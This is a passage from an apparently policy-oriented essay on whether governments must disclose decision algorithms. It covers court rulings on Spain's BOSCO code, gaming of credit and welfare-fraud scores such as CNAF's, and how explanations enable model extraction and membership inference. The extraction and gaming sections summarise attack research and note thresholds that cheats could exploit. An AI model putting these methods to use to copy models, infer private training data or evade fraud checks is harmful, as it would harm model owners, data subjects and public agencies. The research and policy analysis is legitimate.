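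Illinois's records law has a broader exemption, for technical information about data processing. The exemption lists software, file layouts, source listings, user guides and several other items, followed by "any other information that, if disclosed, would jeopardize the security of the system". In 2018 Matt Chapman asked Chicago's Department of Finance for a list of the tables and columns in the database it uses for parking tickets and other citations.

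*Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance* (2023) concerned whether an exemption's words about security applied to its whole list of records or only to "any other information". If they applied to the whole list, the city had to prove that releasing a file layout would be dangerous; otherwise, every file layout was exempt. A trial judge heard expert evidence and ruled for Chapman because the city had not proved a danger. The Illinois Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that file layouts are exempt without proof of harm and that Chapman had requested one.

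Chapman asked for much less information about a parking ticket database than Long and Burnham wanted from ICE, and he got nothing. The list also includes software and source listings, so the same reading would let an Illinois city withhold the program that decides who receives a benefit, even if every line came straight from a published regulation.

### Spain's electricity discount

Spain's highest court for administrative cases considered almost exactly that kind of program. Spanish households that the law classes as vulnerable get 35% off part of their electricity bill, and severely vulnerable ones get 50%. Regulations set the conditions, including income limits that depend on family size and special treatment for large families and some pensioners. The electricity supplier enters an applicant's details into a government program called BOSCO, which checks official databases and shows whether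 the applicant qualifies. The supplier has to follow the result, even though BOSCO gives no reason when it rejects an applicant.

In September 2018, Civio, a non-profit group that monitors public institutions, asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received a description of what the program does and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to applicants in different situations.

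Without access to the code, Civio reported that BOSCO wrongly refused widows and asked large families for consent that the rules did not require. A trial court dismissed the complaint, partly because an applicant whose data BOSCO cannot find can submit documents instead. But under the regulation, the supplier rejects the application in that situation and states the reason. According to *COMENTARIO TRANSPARENCIA ALGORITIMCA* (2025), a Spanish commentary on the case, configuration errors in the program affected thousands of vulnerable people.

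Civio lost again on appeal in 2024. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) describes a government report that figured in the ruling. The report warned that someone with the code could attack BOSCO's systems, mine cryptocurrency on them and reach tax data. The databases connected to BOSCO also record who is disabled and who has suffered gender-based violence, so a break-in could do serious harm.

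On 11 September 2025, in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Tribunal Supremo reversed the earlier rulings and ordered the government to give Civio the code. Spanish law lists interests that can justify secrecy, including public security and intellectual property, but an official who relies on one must show that withholding is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The court reasoned as follows:

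1. Access to public information is a constitutional right, so courts must read the exceptions narrowly.
2. The government owns the copyright in BOSCO, but ownership alone does not defeat the right of access. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs. That purpose carries much less weight when the state writes a program to carry out a public duty and does not compete in a market.
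3. The government can reduce the risk of misuse by attaching conditions, such as a ban on sharing the code or using it for other purposes, or a signed promise of confidentiality.
4. A government cybersecurity body had warned that releasing source code makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe. Because this is true of all source code, accepting it as sufficient would mean that nobody could ever obtain any.
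5. Outside scrutiny can also make a program safer. Officials who expect others to read their code have a reason to write it carefully, and independent readers can find flaws early.
6. The public interest is strong. BOSCO decides who receives a social right, a single mistake repeats itself across many applications, and people who get no reasons struggle to contest a refusal.
7. A description of how the program is supposed to work is not enough, because only the code shows whether the program follows the law.

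The fourth step matters most for other cases. Mehta had rejected ICE's version of the same argument five years earlier, but only as a reason for refusing to separate harmless details from dangerous ones. The Spanish judges went further and required the government to weigh the danger against the public interest. They accepted the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried some risk, but found no account of how serious that risk was for this program.

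The fifth step has less support. The judges cited Spain's own COVID-19 contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published, and European guidelines that recommended doing so. These show that a government can publish a sensitive program's code, but not that publication would make BOSCO safer. BOSCO is also older than the dispute, so its programmers may not have written it for outside readers. A careful government would have someone check the code for flaws before handing it over.

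The third and fifth steps also conflict. If Civio has to keep the code confidential, the wide range of independent readers who were supposed to find its flaws will never see it. A compromise would let Civio show the code to a few security specialists and publish any mismatch with the regulations, but require it to keep other flaws confidential until the government fixes them. The court gave its conditions only as examples, and its order imposes none.

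As a fallback, Civio asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision. This would have let it check the eligibility rules without seeing how BOSCO connects to the tax and social security databases. The court did not need to decide whether that was feasible, because it granted access to all the code. Partial disclosure would still be a sensible starting point for a government with a better-documented security concern.

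Civio won the case but still did not have the code at the end of 2025, more than seven years after first asking for it, according to its management report for that year. The judgment had established a right to check the program, but it had not revealed whether the program contained further mistakes.

### Fixed categories and case-by-case weighing

With a fixed category, officials can answer a request quickly, and judges don't have to estimate how much a schema would help a hacker. Mehta had written in an earlier ruling in the ICE case that "Judges are not cyber specialists". A detailed inquiry can also be slow. In Long and Burnham's case, ICE lost several points only after three rounds of written argument, a hearing with witnesses and a line-by-line review.

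The disadvantage is that a category can cover harmless records, as in Illinois, without anyone having to check whether they are harmless. FOIA's approach to law enforcement records falls between the two. The agency has to describe a risk and separate out what is harmless, but a small risk can justify withholding records of great public interest because the judge never weighs one against the other. The Spanish approach includes that comparison, so the same code might be open in a program that decides benefits and closed in one that selects people for a tax audit.

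However, the American rules would not always produce more secrecy. If a federal agency had written BOSCO, it could not use Exemption 4, which covers only information obtained from outside the government. To use Exemption 7(E), it would have to show that a program for awarding discounts serves a law enforcement purpose. Courts read that phrase broadly enough to include background checks for job applicants, and the agency might argue that BOSCO prevents fraud, but that argument is harder to make for a program that applies published conditions. If a vendor had written BOSCO and kept it secret, the agency would have a much better chance of withholding it under Exemption 4. An agency can therefore make its decision rules harder to obtain by buying them, unless the contract requires disclosure.

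The Spanish court could also suggest conditions that a FOIA judge cannot. A record released under FOIA is available to everyone, so the judge must either withhold a passage or make it public. A protective order avoids this problem, but only for people involved in a lawsuit. When material is too risky to publish but too important to withhold, releasing it to a qualified group under a duty of confidentiality is better than either option, and American legislatures could add this to their records laws.

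### Why a learned model is harder

BOSCO was a favourable case for disclosure because people wrote its rules by hand from a published regulation. If the regulation granted the discount to every large family whatever its income, but the code granted it only to those with incomes below €30,000, anyone who can read code could compare the two and see the mistake. To find it without the code, a tester would have to think of trying a large family with a high income.

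A neural network that had learned to approve applications from past decisions would contain no such line. Its source code would show how it multiplies and adds numbers, but the rule for large families would be spread across its weights, which an order for "the source code" might not include. Even if Civio won the same judgment and received every file, it would still have to find the mistake by running test cases.

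Several steps of the Spanish reasoning would also be weaker:

- **Gaming.** The conditions for the discount are already public, so BOSCO's code gives applicants little new to exploit. A model that looks for tax fraud or false statements relies on patterns that people do not know about.
- **Personal data.** The court noted that BOSCO's code contains no applicant's data. A judge could not assume the same of a large network's weights, since networks can memorise training data.
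- **Security.** Programmers can usually repair a flaw in ordinary code once somebody reports it. The owner of a neural network may have to retrain it to remove even some of the weaknesses that an attacker finds in its weights.
- **Ownership.** Many agencies would adapt a model that a company had built, and the company does compete in a market. The argument that copyright matters less for a program the state wrote would not apply to the company's part.

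Separating exempt material from material that can be released is also harder with a neural network. OPM's claim that harmful and harmless material were inextricably intertwined was doubtful for 3,241 separate files, but it would be almost literally true of a network's weights. An agency cannot black out the weights that detect fraud and release those that read an address, because the same weights usually contribute to both.

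An agency can release the documents around the model separately from the model itself, including the list of inputs, the description of the training data, the instructions to staff and the test results. The Spanish ministry had to release BOSCO's specification and test cases six years before it lost the argument over the code. For a neural network, test results are likely to be more useful to the public than the weights, provided the agency publishes enough of them to show errors for different groups. An agency that has never run such tests has no results to release, and a records law does not require it to run them.

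The Spanish court's demand for specifics still applies to any kind of model. An agency can reasonably say that releasing a fraud model's weights would let people search for false claims that would pass. It should not be able to withhold the model's error rates for the same reason, since they would help a fraudster far less.

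## Gaming: when knowing the rule changes behaviour

An agency that withholds a fraud model's weights predicts that people who learn the rule will change their behaviour and spoil the results. NYU Law's *Inner Workings* lists tax audits, terrorism prevention, credit and life insurance among the fields where governments and companies make this argument. The prediction is sometimes right, depending on what the inputs are and how hard they are to change.

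### What counts as gaming

A lender cannot observe in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it relies on stand-ins such as missed payments. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes gaming as deliberately exploiting the gap between such stand-ins and what they are meant to measure. In its example, an algorithm estimates health from food purchases and a fitness tracker. Someone could improve his estimate by exercising and eating well, which would also improve his health, or he could game it by buying carrots he never eats and putting the tracker on his dog.

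By the same test, an applicant to the invented lender improves when she starts paying on time, but games the score if she stays at her address only to collect 2 points a year. Some cases are harder to classify. A borrower who pays on time only for the points has improved if the habit lasts, but has gamed the score if she stops once she has the loan. Bambauer and Zarsky count home buyers who take out credit cards and pay them off as gaming, though a lender could reply that paying off the cards shows they can keep up with a bill.

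Lying is different because the applicant misreports her circumstances instead of changing them, for instance by claiming ten years at an address after living there for three. Bambauer and Zarsky treat this as a kind of gaming, but it has its own remedy, since the lender can ask for proof. A liar can learn from a published rule which lies would help most, so the lender should check the inputs that earn the most points. Breaking into the lender's computer to alter a record is not gaming, and the point table would not help anyone do it.

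### The argument for secrecy

The case for withholding a rule runs as follows:

1. If the owner publishes the rule, people will learn it.
2. They can change their inputs cheaply.
3. The changes will make the decisions less accurate.
4. So the owner should keep the rule secret.

People often learn the rules that affect them even when nobody publishes them. Bambauer and Zarsky mention drivers who avoid main roads on New Year's Eve, whether or not they have been drinking, because they expect police checkpoints. They also note that gaming takes information, time and money, so wealthier and better-educated people are usually better placed to do it. Secrecy can widen that advantage, because an applicant with a paid adviser will learn more about a hidden rule than one without.

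Some inputs are much harder to change than others. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) uses this difficulty as one test of whether gaming is possible at all. Age at first arrest is fixed, while an applicant can add a year at her address only by waiting a year or lying.

Cofone and Strandburg also ask how closely the inputs track what ought to decide the outcome, and whether changing them leads to mistaken decisions. Gaming may not cause mistakes. If every applicant to the invented lender gained 2 points, the lender could raise its pass mark from 30 to 32 and approve the same people. If a reliable borrower with 29 points games the score to gain one more, the lender avoids wrongly rejecting them. The lender's decisions become less accurate when only some applicants gain points and some of those are bad risks.

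Cofone and Strandburg conclude that people can game decisions in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure. Their conclusion is about how often the premises all hold, so an owner can still show that they hold for a particular input. But the owner would also have to explain why other defences won't work. Bambauer and Zarsky list several: collecting more data, making the model more complex, adding randomness, changing the model often, and using inputs that people can't easily alter. Most of these make a decision harder to explain or contest. Using inputs that people can't easily alter avoids that problem and reduces the need for secrecy, but it may seem unfair because it leaves people with less power to improve their results.

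### A model of the contest

Computer scientists study this problem under the name strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set it up as a game between a decision-maker, whom they call Jury, and an applicant, whom they call Contestant:

1. Jury chooses a rule *f*, which accepts or rejects any set of inputs.
2. Contestant, whose true inputs are *x*, learns about *f* and may present different inputs *y*, at a cost of *c*(*x*, *y*).
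3. Jury applies *f* to *y*.

Contestant picks the *y* that gives the best result after subtracting the cost. She therefore changes her inputs only if she can get accepted at a cost below what acceptance is worth to her. Jury wants its decision on *y* to match the correct decision on *x*, and chooses *f* knowing how Contestant will respond.

A small example illustrates Jury's best reply. Suppose twelve people apply to the lender, one at each whole score from 24 to 35, and those with 30 or more would repay. Applicants can buy extra points for €100 each, perhaps by paying to keep an old address on file, but these points don't affect whether they would repay. Approval is worth €450 to each applicant, so nobody will buy more than four points.

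| What the lender does | What applicants do | Wrong decisions | Applicants' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a pass mark of 30 | Those with 26 to 29 buy their way up to 30 | 4 bad risks approved | €1,000 |
| Publishes a pass mark of 34 | Those with 30 to 33 buy their way up to 34 | None | €1,000 |
| Hides a pass mark of 30 | Nothing, because they have no idea what to aim for | None | €0 |
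| Hides a pass mark of 34 | Those with 26 to 29 buy their way up to 30, which was last year's mark | 4 good risks refused | €1,000 |

Publishing a mark of 34 makes every decision correct, because an applicant with 29 would have to spend €500 to reach it. But reliable applicants then pay for points that are no evidence of reliability, much as some people in Germany felt they had to plan house moves around their SCHUFA score. Hiding a mark of 30 gives the best result in the table if applicants don't buy points. If they guess the mark correctly, the result is the same as in the first row.

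No single published mark is right for everyone if some applicants can buy points more cheaply than others. At €70 a point, someone with 28 can reach 34 for €420. To keep out everyone below 30, the lender would have to raise the mark to 36, but reliable applicants with 30 or 31 who pay €100 a point could not afford to reach it.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that, for a broad class of costs, bring Jury's error as close as desired to the lowest possible. That minimum can be well above zero, as it is when costs differ. With other kinds of cost, finding the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that no fast method can always find even a rule that small adjustments cannot improve, unless two classes of problems that researchers believe are different turn out to be the same. These are worst-case results.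 A lender choosing one pass mark can try every possible mark, but the owner of a complex model can't count on finding a rule that still works well once published.

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers a situation similar to the last row of the table, in which applicants know only past rules, as when students have seen only last year's admission cutoffs. If applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, the limit on how many mistakes the decision-maker can make rises by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) or *k*. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how long applicants remember old rules, and *k* is the largest number of starting positions from which people can reach the same altered position. With γ at 0.9, the first factor is 10. A typical lender may make fewer mistakes than the limit allows, but the result suggests that hiding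 a rule can hurt its owner.

Secrecy may also become less effective as applicants observe more decisions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) includes an experiment in which simulated applicants start with a set of possible rules and update their beliefs each time they observe a decision. If the decisions contain enough information to identify the rule, the system's accuracy should approach its accuracy under full disclosure. The experiment used decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions. Applicants would need far more observations to work out a large neural network, though someone gaming the system needs to learn only the part that affects her own case.

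### What welfare agencies were hiding

Like the IRS with its audit scores, agencies that look for benefit fraud argue that disclosure would let people adapt their conduct. The Dutch government gave this reason for keeping secret the risk indicators in SyRI, a system that combined records from several public bodies to flag people for investigation of benefit, tax and labour fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside could verify how the system worked. The ruling ended SyRI but did not make the indicators public, so it left open whether people could have exploited them.

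Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model offers better evidence. The consultancy Accenture built it for the city, and journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Wired published an investigation of it in March 2023. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that officials had sent them key information by accident. The journalists found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, command of Dutch, whether someone played sports, and how often someone had emailed the city.

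A claimant can't change her age and is unlikely to learn Dutch just to avoid an interview, but she could easily send fewer emails or take up a sport. A city that fears people will exploit such inputs would do better to stop using them than to hide them, because they have little to do with whether someone is entitled to benefits. The model combined many decision trees, so the effect of one input depended on the others. Even with the full list of inputs, a claimant would have struggled to predict how sending fewer emails would change her score. The same is true of neural networks.

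### The French score, before and after publication

France's family benefits fund, CNAF, pays 13.8 million households a month and scores them to help staff choose which files to check. Journalists asked for the source code in 2021, and CNAF released it with the variables redacted, as Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* recounts. In *Contrôle des ayants droits de la CNAF à partir de leurs données*, the member of parliament Aurélien Saintoul then asked the government for a complete list of variables. The government replied in October 2023 that CNAF had to be careful about disclosure because ill-intentioned people might devise ways around the checks. It cited increasingly sophisticated fraud but did not name any variable that such people could exploit.

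On 15 January 2026, CNAF published the code of a new version that had just come into use. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) lists the variables, thresholds and weights. The score estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over at least six months, which was true of 18% of the households in the sample used to build it. It is a logistic regression, a formula in which each input multiplies the odds of the outcome. For example, an input with an odds ratio of 2.9 would raise a household's risk from 18% to about 39%.

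The new version contains two models, one for the months before the state began filling in claimants' income for them and one for the months since. The table shows five inputs from the newer model.

| Input | Odds ratio | How a claimant could get a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| A child over 19 in the household | 2.1 | Have the child move out |
| Average benefits above €1,400 a month, compared with under €200 | 2.9 | Give up benefits |
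| A legal guardian who manages the file | 0.3 | Come under guardianship |
| At least two changes in entitlement to the minimum-income benefit within 24 months | 1.8 | Keep a steadier income, or not claim when entitled |
| At least two income declarations with unverified downward corrections averaging over €150 a month | 2.9 | Make smaller corrections, or none |

Correcting the pre-filled income figure is the only easy way to game the score. A claimant who wanted to understate her income could keep her corrections just below €150 a month, but this would limit her gain. An honest claimant might leave a mistake in the figure uncorrected to avoid a check, and lose benefits as a result. CNAF's ethics committee heard that such corrections are rare and usually wrong, according to minutes published by CNAF (2025). The agency therefore has a reason to check them and a plausible reason to keep this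 one threshold secret.

Another input, maintenance payments, offers nothing to exploit. In the older of the two models, declaring that one receives them has the same odds ratio (1.9) as declaring that one does not, so a claimant who changed her answer from yes to no would get the same score.

Most of the people CNAF checks are not trying to cheat. In 2024 the score led to 166,000 checks, 7% of which found fraud. CNAF says these checks are meant to find mistakes in what people declare. People who don't know they have made a mistake have no reason to hide it, though they may still want to avoid an inspection.

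The version that CNAF refused to disclose might have been easier to game. Amnesty International's *France government must stop using dangerous AI-powered surveillance* lists inputs that raised the earlier score: low income, unemployment, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, spending much of one's income on rent, and working while disabled. Changing any of these would be far harder for a claimant than going through a check. For the new version, CNAF excluded data on how people contact it, such as website logins and phone calls, on ethical grounds. Claimants could have changed those habits with almost no effort, so excluding the data also made the new version safer to publish.

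Five days after publication, CNAF was still defending secrecy before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026). La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, is one of fifteen organisations asking the court to end the scoring. It requested the previous version on 28 January and had received no answer when it filed this brief. It argues that a characteristic protected by discrimination law, such as family situation, directly disadvantages people whenever its odds ratio is above 1. CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. Outsiders can now test the complaint against the actual weights.

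CNAF is also well placed to detect any harm from publication, because it checks about 6,000 randomly chosen files a year. If the score gets worse at finding overpayments while the random checks show that overpayments are as common as before, gaming could be the reason, but so could the change to pre-filled income. CNAF already plans to compare the score's results with those of a random draw and of checking the households that receive the most.

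The French formula has few inputs, and most of them are facts about a household that are hard to change. A neural network that reads a claimant's letters would be easier to game, because rewording a letter takes little effort. Someone with the weights could have a computer try thousands of wordings until one lowered the score. The agency could still disclose its error rates and the fact that it scores letters.

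### Disclosing enough without publishing everything

An owner that can point to a gameable threshold could publish the inputs and the direction of their effects but withhold the threshold itself. For example, CNAF could say that repeated, large downward corrections make a check more likely, without mentioning €150. A claimant would then know what might draw attention to her file, but a cheat could not aim to stay just below the threshold. But an honest claimant could not work out her own score without help from an expert bound to secrecy.

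*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a version of this in which the law requires a system's owner to disclose some of the rule, and applicants learn a range of possible rules instead of the actual one. The lender might say that each year at an address earns between 0 and 4 points. An applicant who wants to be sure of passing would have to assume 0, so she would have no reason to stay at an address for the points. The paper compares this to an interview that might test either of two subjects, which favours candidates who are already good at both. But the paper assumes the owner chooses the range that makes its decisions most accurate. That range may be too wide to help an applicant understand a refusal, so a regulator would have to limit its width.

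Retired versions are natural candidates for publication because nobody can game a rule that is no longer in use. They also matter most to the people they were used on, which is why La Quadrature du Net wants the version that was running when it brought its case. But publishing an old rule reveals the new one if the two are nearly the same. If they differ, applicants may prepare for the wrong rule, as in the last row of the lender's table. An owner can reduce that danger by saying which inputs have changed.

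A third option is to give reasons only after the decision, as American lenders do. The person can contest the result but cannot use the explanation to influence it beforehand. This works best for decisions that people face once. CNAF recalculates its scores every month, so someone who learned why it chose her file could use that information to affect later scores. But from March 2026 the agency waits at least 24 months between score-driven checks on the same household, and by then some of the facts behind the first check will have changed. She could still tell her neighbours, and claimants could pool their explanations as the lender's applicants could pool their letters.

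## How much an explanation reveals about the model

People who pool enough explanations may be able to copy the scoring system. Computer scientists use the term "model extraction" for rebuilding a model, exactly or approximately, from its answers or explanations. An exact copy has the same weights as the original. An approximate copy may work quite differently inside but reaches the same decision for most people, which is often enough for a competitor or a cheat.

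### Copying the lender's formula

Four applicants who pool their scores have four equations, enough to solve for the invented lender's four numbers. In the simplest case, each score reveals one of those numbers.

| Missed payments | Years at address | Age of account | Score | What the score reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | The starting value is 40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 32 | A missed payment costs 8 points |
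| 0 | 1 | 0 | 42 | A year at the address earns 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 41 | A year of the account earns 0.5 |

Real records are messier, but almost any four are enough unless one of their equations follows from the others. For example, if all four applicants had missed two payments, nobody could separate the effect of a missed payment from the starting value.

A feature attribution can reveal more. If the lender reports the slope for each input, which is the number of points that one more unit adds or removes, the applicant learns −8, 2 and 0.5 from a single explanation. If she also knows her score of 24, she can work out the rest of the model. Her inputs contribute −24 + 6 + 2 = −16, so the starting value must be 40.

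The attribution of −24, +6 and +2, which compares her with someone who has zero for every input, reveals just as much. She knows her own record, so she can find the points per unit of each input by dividing −24 by three missed payments, 6 by three years and 2 by four years. Comparing her with a typical applicant is safer if the lender keeps the typical record secret, but a second applicant's attribution can still reveal the points per missed payment. Someone with one missed payment would get 0 for that input where she got −16, so the 16 points must come from her two extra missed payments, at 8 points each.

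When American lenders refuse an application for credit, they give only the main reasons. An applicant might learn that missed payments counted most against them, but not whether the formula deducts 8 points for each one or 80.

### What a counterfactual gives away

Suppose the lender treats all three inputs as continuous, allowing values such as 0.7 of a missed payment, and tells the refused applicant the nearest point at which it would have approved her. "Nearest" means closest in a straight line when each input is plotted on its own axis.

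1. She is 6 points short, so the changes must satisfy −8 × (change in missed payments) + 2 × (change in years at address) + 0.5 × (change in age of account) = 6.
2. A flat surface separates the approved points from the refused ones. The shortest route to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, which here means changing the inputs in proportion to their weights: −8, 2 and 0.5.
3. If each change is *k* times the weight, the score rises by *k* × (8² + 2² + 0.5²) = 68.25*k*. This must equal 6, so *k* is about 0.088.
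4. The changes are therefore about −0.70, +0.18 and +0.04.

Anyone who sees her record and the counterfactual can work out the lender's rule. Before rounding, the changes are in the ratio −16 : 4 : 1, and so are the weights. The boundary also passes through the counterfactual point, so the lender approves an applicant when −16 × (missed payments) + 4 × (years at address) + (age of account) is at least −20. This rule reproduces every decision the lender makes. It does not reveal the scale, because a lender that doubled all its points and its pass mark would report the same counterfactual.

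The lender would more likely write, "With two missed payments instead of three, we would have approved you." She learns from this that the third missed payment lowered her score by at least the amount she fell short, but nothing about the other two inputs, since a lender that ignored them and refused everyone with three missed payments could send the same letter.

Offering alternatives reveals more. Suppose the lender adds that she would also have passed with six years at her address or a sixteen-year-old account, and that these are the smallest whole numbers that work. Three more years at the address are enough but two are not, so each year is worth between a third and a half of her shortfall. Twelve more years of the account are enough but eleven are not, so each year is worth between a twelfth and an eleventh. A year at the address must therefore count between 3.7 and 6 times as much as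 a year of the account, and the true figure is 4.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves how many exact counterfactuals are enough to determine the decision boundary of any linear model, which gives each input one fixed weight. The number depends on how the model's owner measures the size of a change to the inputs.

| What the owner reports | Enough for *p* inputs | Enough for the lender |
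|---|---|---|
| Smallest straight-line change | 1 counterfactual | 1 |
| Smallest total change, adding up the changes to each input | *p* + 1 counterfactuals | 4 |
| Smallest straight-line change, with a safety margin | 1 counterfactual and 1 plain decision | 2 |
| Smallest total change, with a safety margin | *p* + 1 of each | 8 |

A counterfactual with the smallest total change reveals less because the owner can always achieve it by altering a single input. The lender would report 0.75 fewer missed payments, which reveals one point on the boundary but not its slope. A safety margin makes a counterfactual robust, so the applicant would still pass if her circumstances changed slightly. It also moves the reported point away from the boundary, so a copier also needs decisions given without explanations.

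Otto and colleagues recommend both choices to owners who want privacy. The gain is small for the lender, because a copier would need eight answers instead of one to work out its formula. Their proofs assume exact answers, inputs that can take any value, and a copier who picks the questions. A letter that counts missed payments in whole numbers does not meet the second assumption. For a single letter, this protects the lender more than its choice of distance does.

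### From formulas to neural networks

Early experiments showed that models on commercial services could be copied in much the same way. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that ran models for customers, and rebuilt them from the answers alone. Both services attached a precise probability to each answer. For logistic regression, each probability gives one equation, so copying a yes-or-no model with *d* inputs takes *d* + 1 answers. Copying one such model on Amazon, along with the way the service prepared its inputs, took 1,485 automated queries and 149 seconds. The copy matched the original on every case they tested. Two decision trees on BigML took 1,150 and 4,013 queries.

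Answers without probabilities reveal much less. When the researchers could see only the decisions, an exact method for linear models needed about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as with probabilities. Copying small neural networks took an average of 108,200 queries, and the copies agreed with the originals on about 99% of test cases.

Two years later, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, measured what explanations add. They studied gradients, which are lists of slopes like the lender's −8, 2 and 0.5. One gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. For a network with a single middle layer of *h* units, they proved that roughly *h* log *h* queries are enough to reconstruct it under certain conditions, however many inputs it has. This is close to the minimum, because a network with *d* inputs has *dh* + *h* weights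 and each gradient supplies only about *d* numbers, so the number of queries can't be much lower than *h*.

In experiments, a copy of a small network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 ordinary answers. Copying the same kind of network trained on harder pictures took 100 gradients or 10,000 ordinary answers. For two larger networks, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over nearby inputs, a common way to make an explanation easier to read, gave almost no protection against copying.

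These gradients were lists of hundreds of precise numbers, which a refusal letter would not include. The experiments are good evidence against offering raw gradients to anyone who asks, but they provide little evidence about what explanations written for the people affected would reveal about the model.

### One letter, many letters and unlimited queries

A single detailed explanation can be enough to copy a simple scoring model, but not a neural network, which has far more weights than one explanation has numbers. For a hypothetical network with 1,000 inputs and a million weights, a full gradient has 1,000 numbers, so an exact copy would need at least 1,000 gradients, even if none of them repeated information from another.

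A refusal letter contains far less information than the model's weights. If a lender names four main reasons, in order, from a list of 30 factors, it can send 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 = 657,720 different ordered lists. One letter therefore carries at most about 19 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A million weights stored at 16 bits each take up 16 million bits, so it would take more than 800,000 letters to determine them all. An approximate copy needs much less information, but still far more than one person receives.

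Pooling matters most for simple scores. If each of SCHUFA's twelve criteria had ten levels, each with its own number of points, the table would contain 120 secret values. A statement showing one person's points for each criterion would reveal twelve of them. Ten people with no levels in common could together reveal the whole table, and if every level were equally common, about fifty people chosen at random would probably be enough. SCHUFA scores tens of millions of people, so any organisation that gives such statements to everyone should assume that its point table will become public.

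Decisions given without explanations also reveal more about a model as they accumulate. Otto and colleagues work out what a set of yes-or-no answers reveals when nobody chose the questions. If a linear model refuses someone with three missed payments and approves an otherwise identical person with two, it must also refuse an otherwise identical person with four. Each new pair of decisions settles more cases in this way. But real applicants tend to resemble one another, so their decision letters may reveal how a neural network treats ordinary cases but not unusual ones.

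Automated queries remove both limits, because the copier can choose any case and ask as often as the service allows. Tramèr and colleagues got 1,485 answers from Amazon in two and a half minutes. Someone who applied for one loan a month would need almost 124 years to get as many. That many queries would have cost 74 cents at the lowest price Google then let model owners charge, 50 cents per thousand.

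Copying a larger network takes more queries, but automation still makes it feasible. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies that used explanations to attack models or people's privacy, describes a copy of an image classifier that reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries. Those queries returned gradients as explanations, while an earlier method without explanations needed 20 million queries. No group of refused applicants could have collected even 2.5 million responses.

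An owner can give every affected person a fairly detailed explanation without letting strangers test as many invented applicants as they like. A public "what if" calculator would help applicants plan, but a program could send it thousands of made-up records an hour. For a neural network, the owner could limit the calculator to people with a real application and let each of them try a few dozen changes.

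### Do the explanations cause the leak?

When someone copies a model through a service that gives both answers and explanations, most of the information they need may come from the answers. Oksuz and colleagues argue that researchers should measure what the explanations add by running the same attack with and without them, changing nothing else. Many of the studies they reviewed also changed the method of attack, so their results cannot show how much the explanations added.

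*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on models that use tables of data. The study covered six public datasets and five types of model, including logistic regression and decision trees, and allowed 1,000 queries for each dataset except the smallest, which got 100. The copier also received the model's probabilities, knew what type of model it was, and had some similar data. The study measured success as the share of unseen cases on which the copy agreed with the original.

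An existing attack uses two popular attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, to choose its next query. Both methods rank the inputs by influence. LIME also reports ranges, such as "income between €20,000 and €35,000", and the attack tries the ends of those ranges as input values.

On average, choosing inputs at random worked as well as following SHAP's ranking. The mean difference was 0.16 percentage points in favour of random choice, with a margin of error that included zero. LIME's rankings did no better, but its ranges helped by 6.7 points on average and by 41 in the best case. By default, however, LIME sets these ranges by dividing background data into quarters, so they describe the data and not the model. The attack did just as well with ranges the researchers computed from the copier's own data. The service's ranges had a clear advantage, of about 5 points, only when the copier's data lacked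 most of the categories the model had to recognise.

They then built a stronger attack that uses no explanations. Its copies agreed with the originals in 80.1% of cases, compared with 76.3% for the earlier attack with full explanations. The new attack did slightly worse than the earlier one on the two datasets containing only categories, such as a mushroom's colour.

A service that answers unlimited queries with precise probabilities would therefore gain little by withholding explanations of this kind. The attack used only the order of the attributions, so the study does not show that attributions are harmless. The lender's example shows how much their actual values can reveal about a linear formula. The 80.1% is also an underestimate of what precise probabilities can reveal. One dataset has 7 inputs and 17 crops to choose from. The method of Tramèr and colleagues could copy a logistic regression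 of that size from 136 answers (17 × 8), whereas the new attack used up to 1,000 and reached 91.6% agreement.

### Whose records were in the training data

An explanation can also leak information about people. In a membership inference attack, someone who has a person's record tries to find out whether the developers trained the model on it. This matters when membership itself reveals something private, as it would for a model trained only on patients of an addiction clinic. The attack works because a model often responds a little differently to examples it was trained on than to new ones, and its explanations may differ too.

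In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested 15 explanation methods on networks that classify photographs and traffic signs. They set the attack to wrongly flag only one in a thousand images from outside the training data, and measured what percentage of the training images it caught. Guessing would catch 0.1%. The table shows the percentage caught for the CIFAR-10 photographs before and after the researchers changed the explanations to leak less.

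| Explanation method | Default settings | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.04 | 0.00 |
| LIME | 10.26 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients, which adds up slopes between a blank image and the real one | 4.88 | 0.34 |
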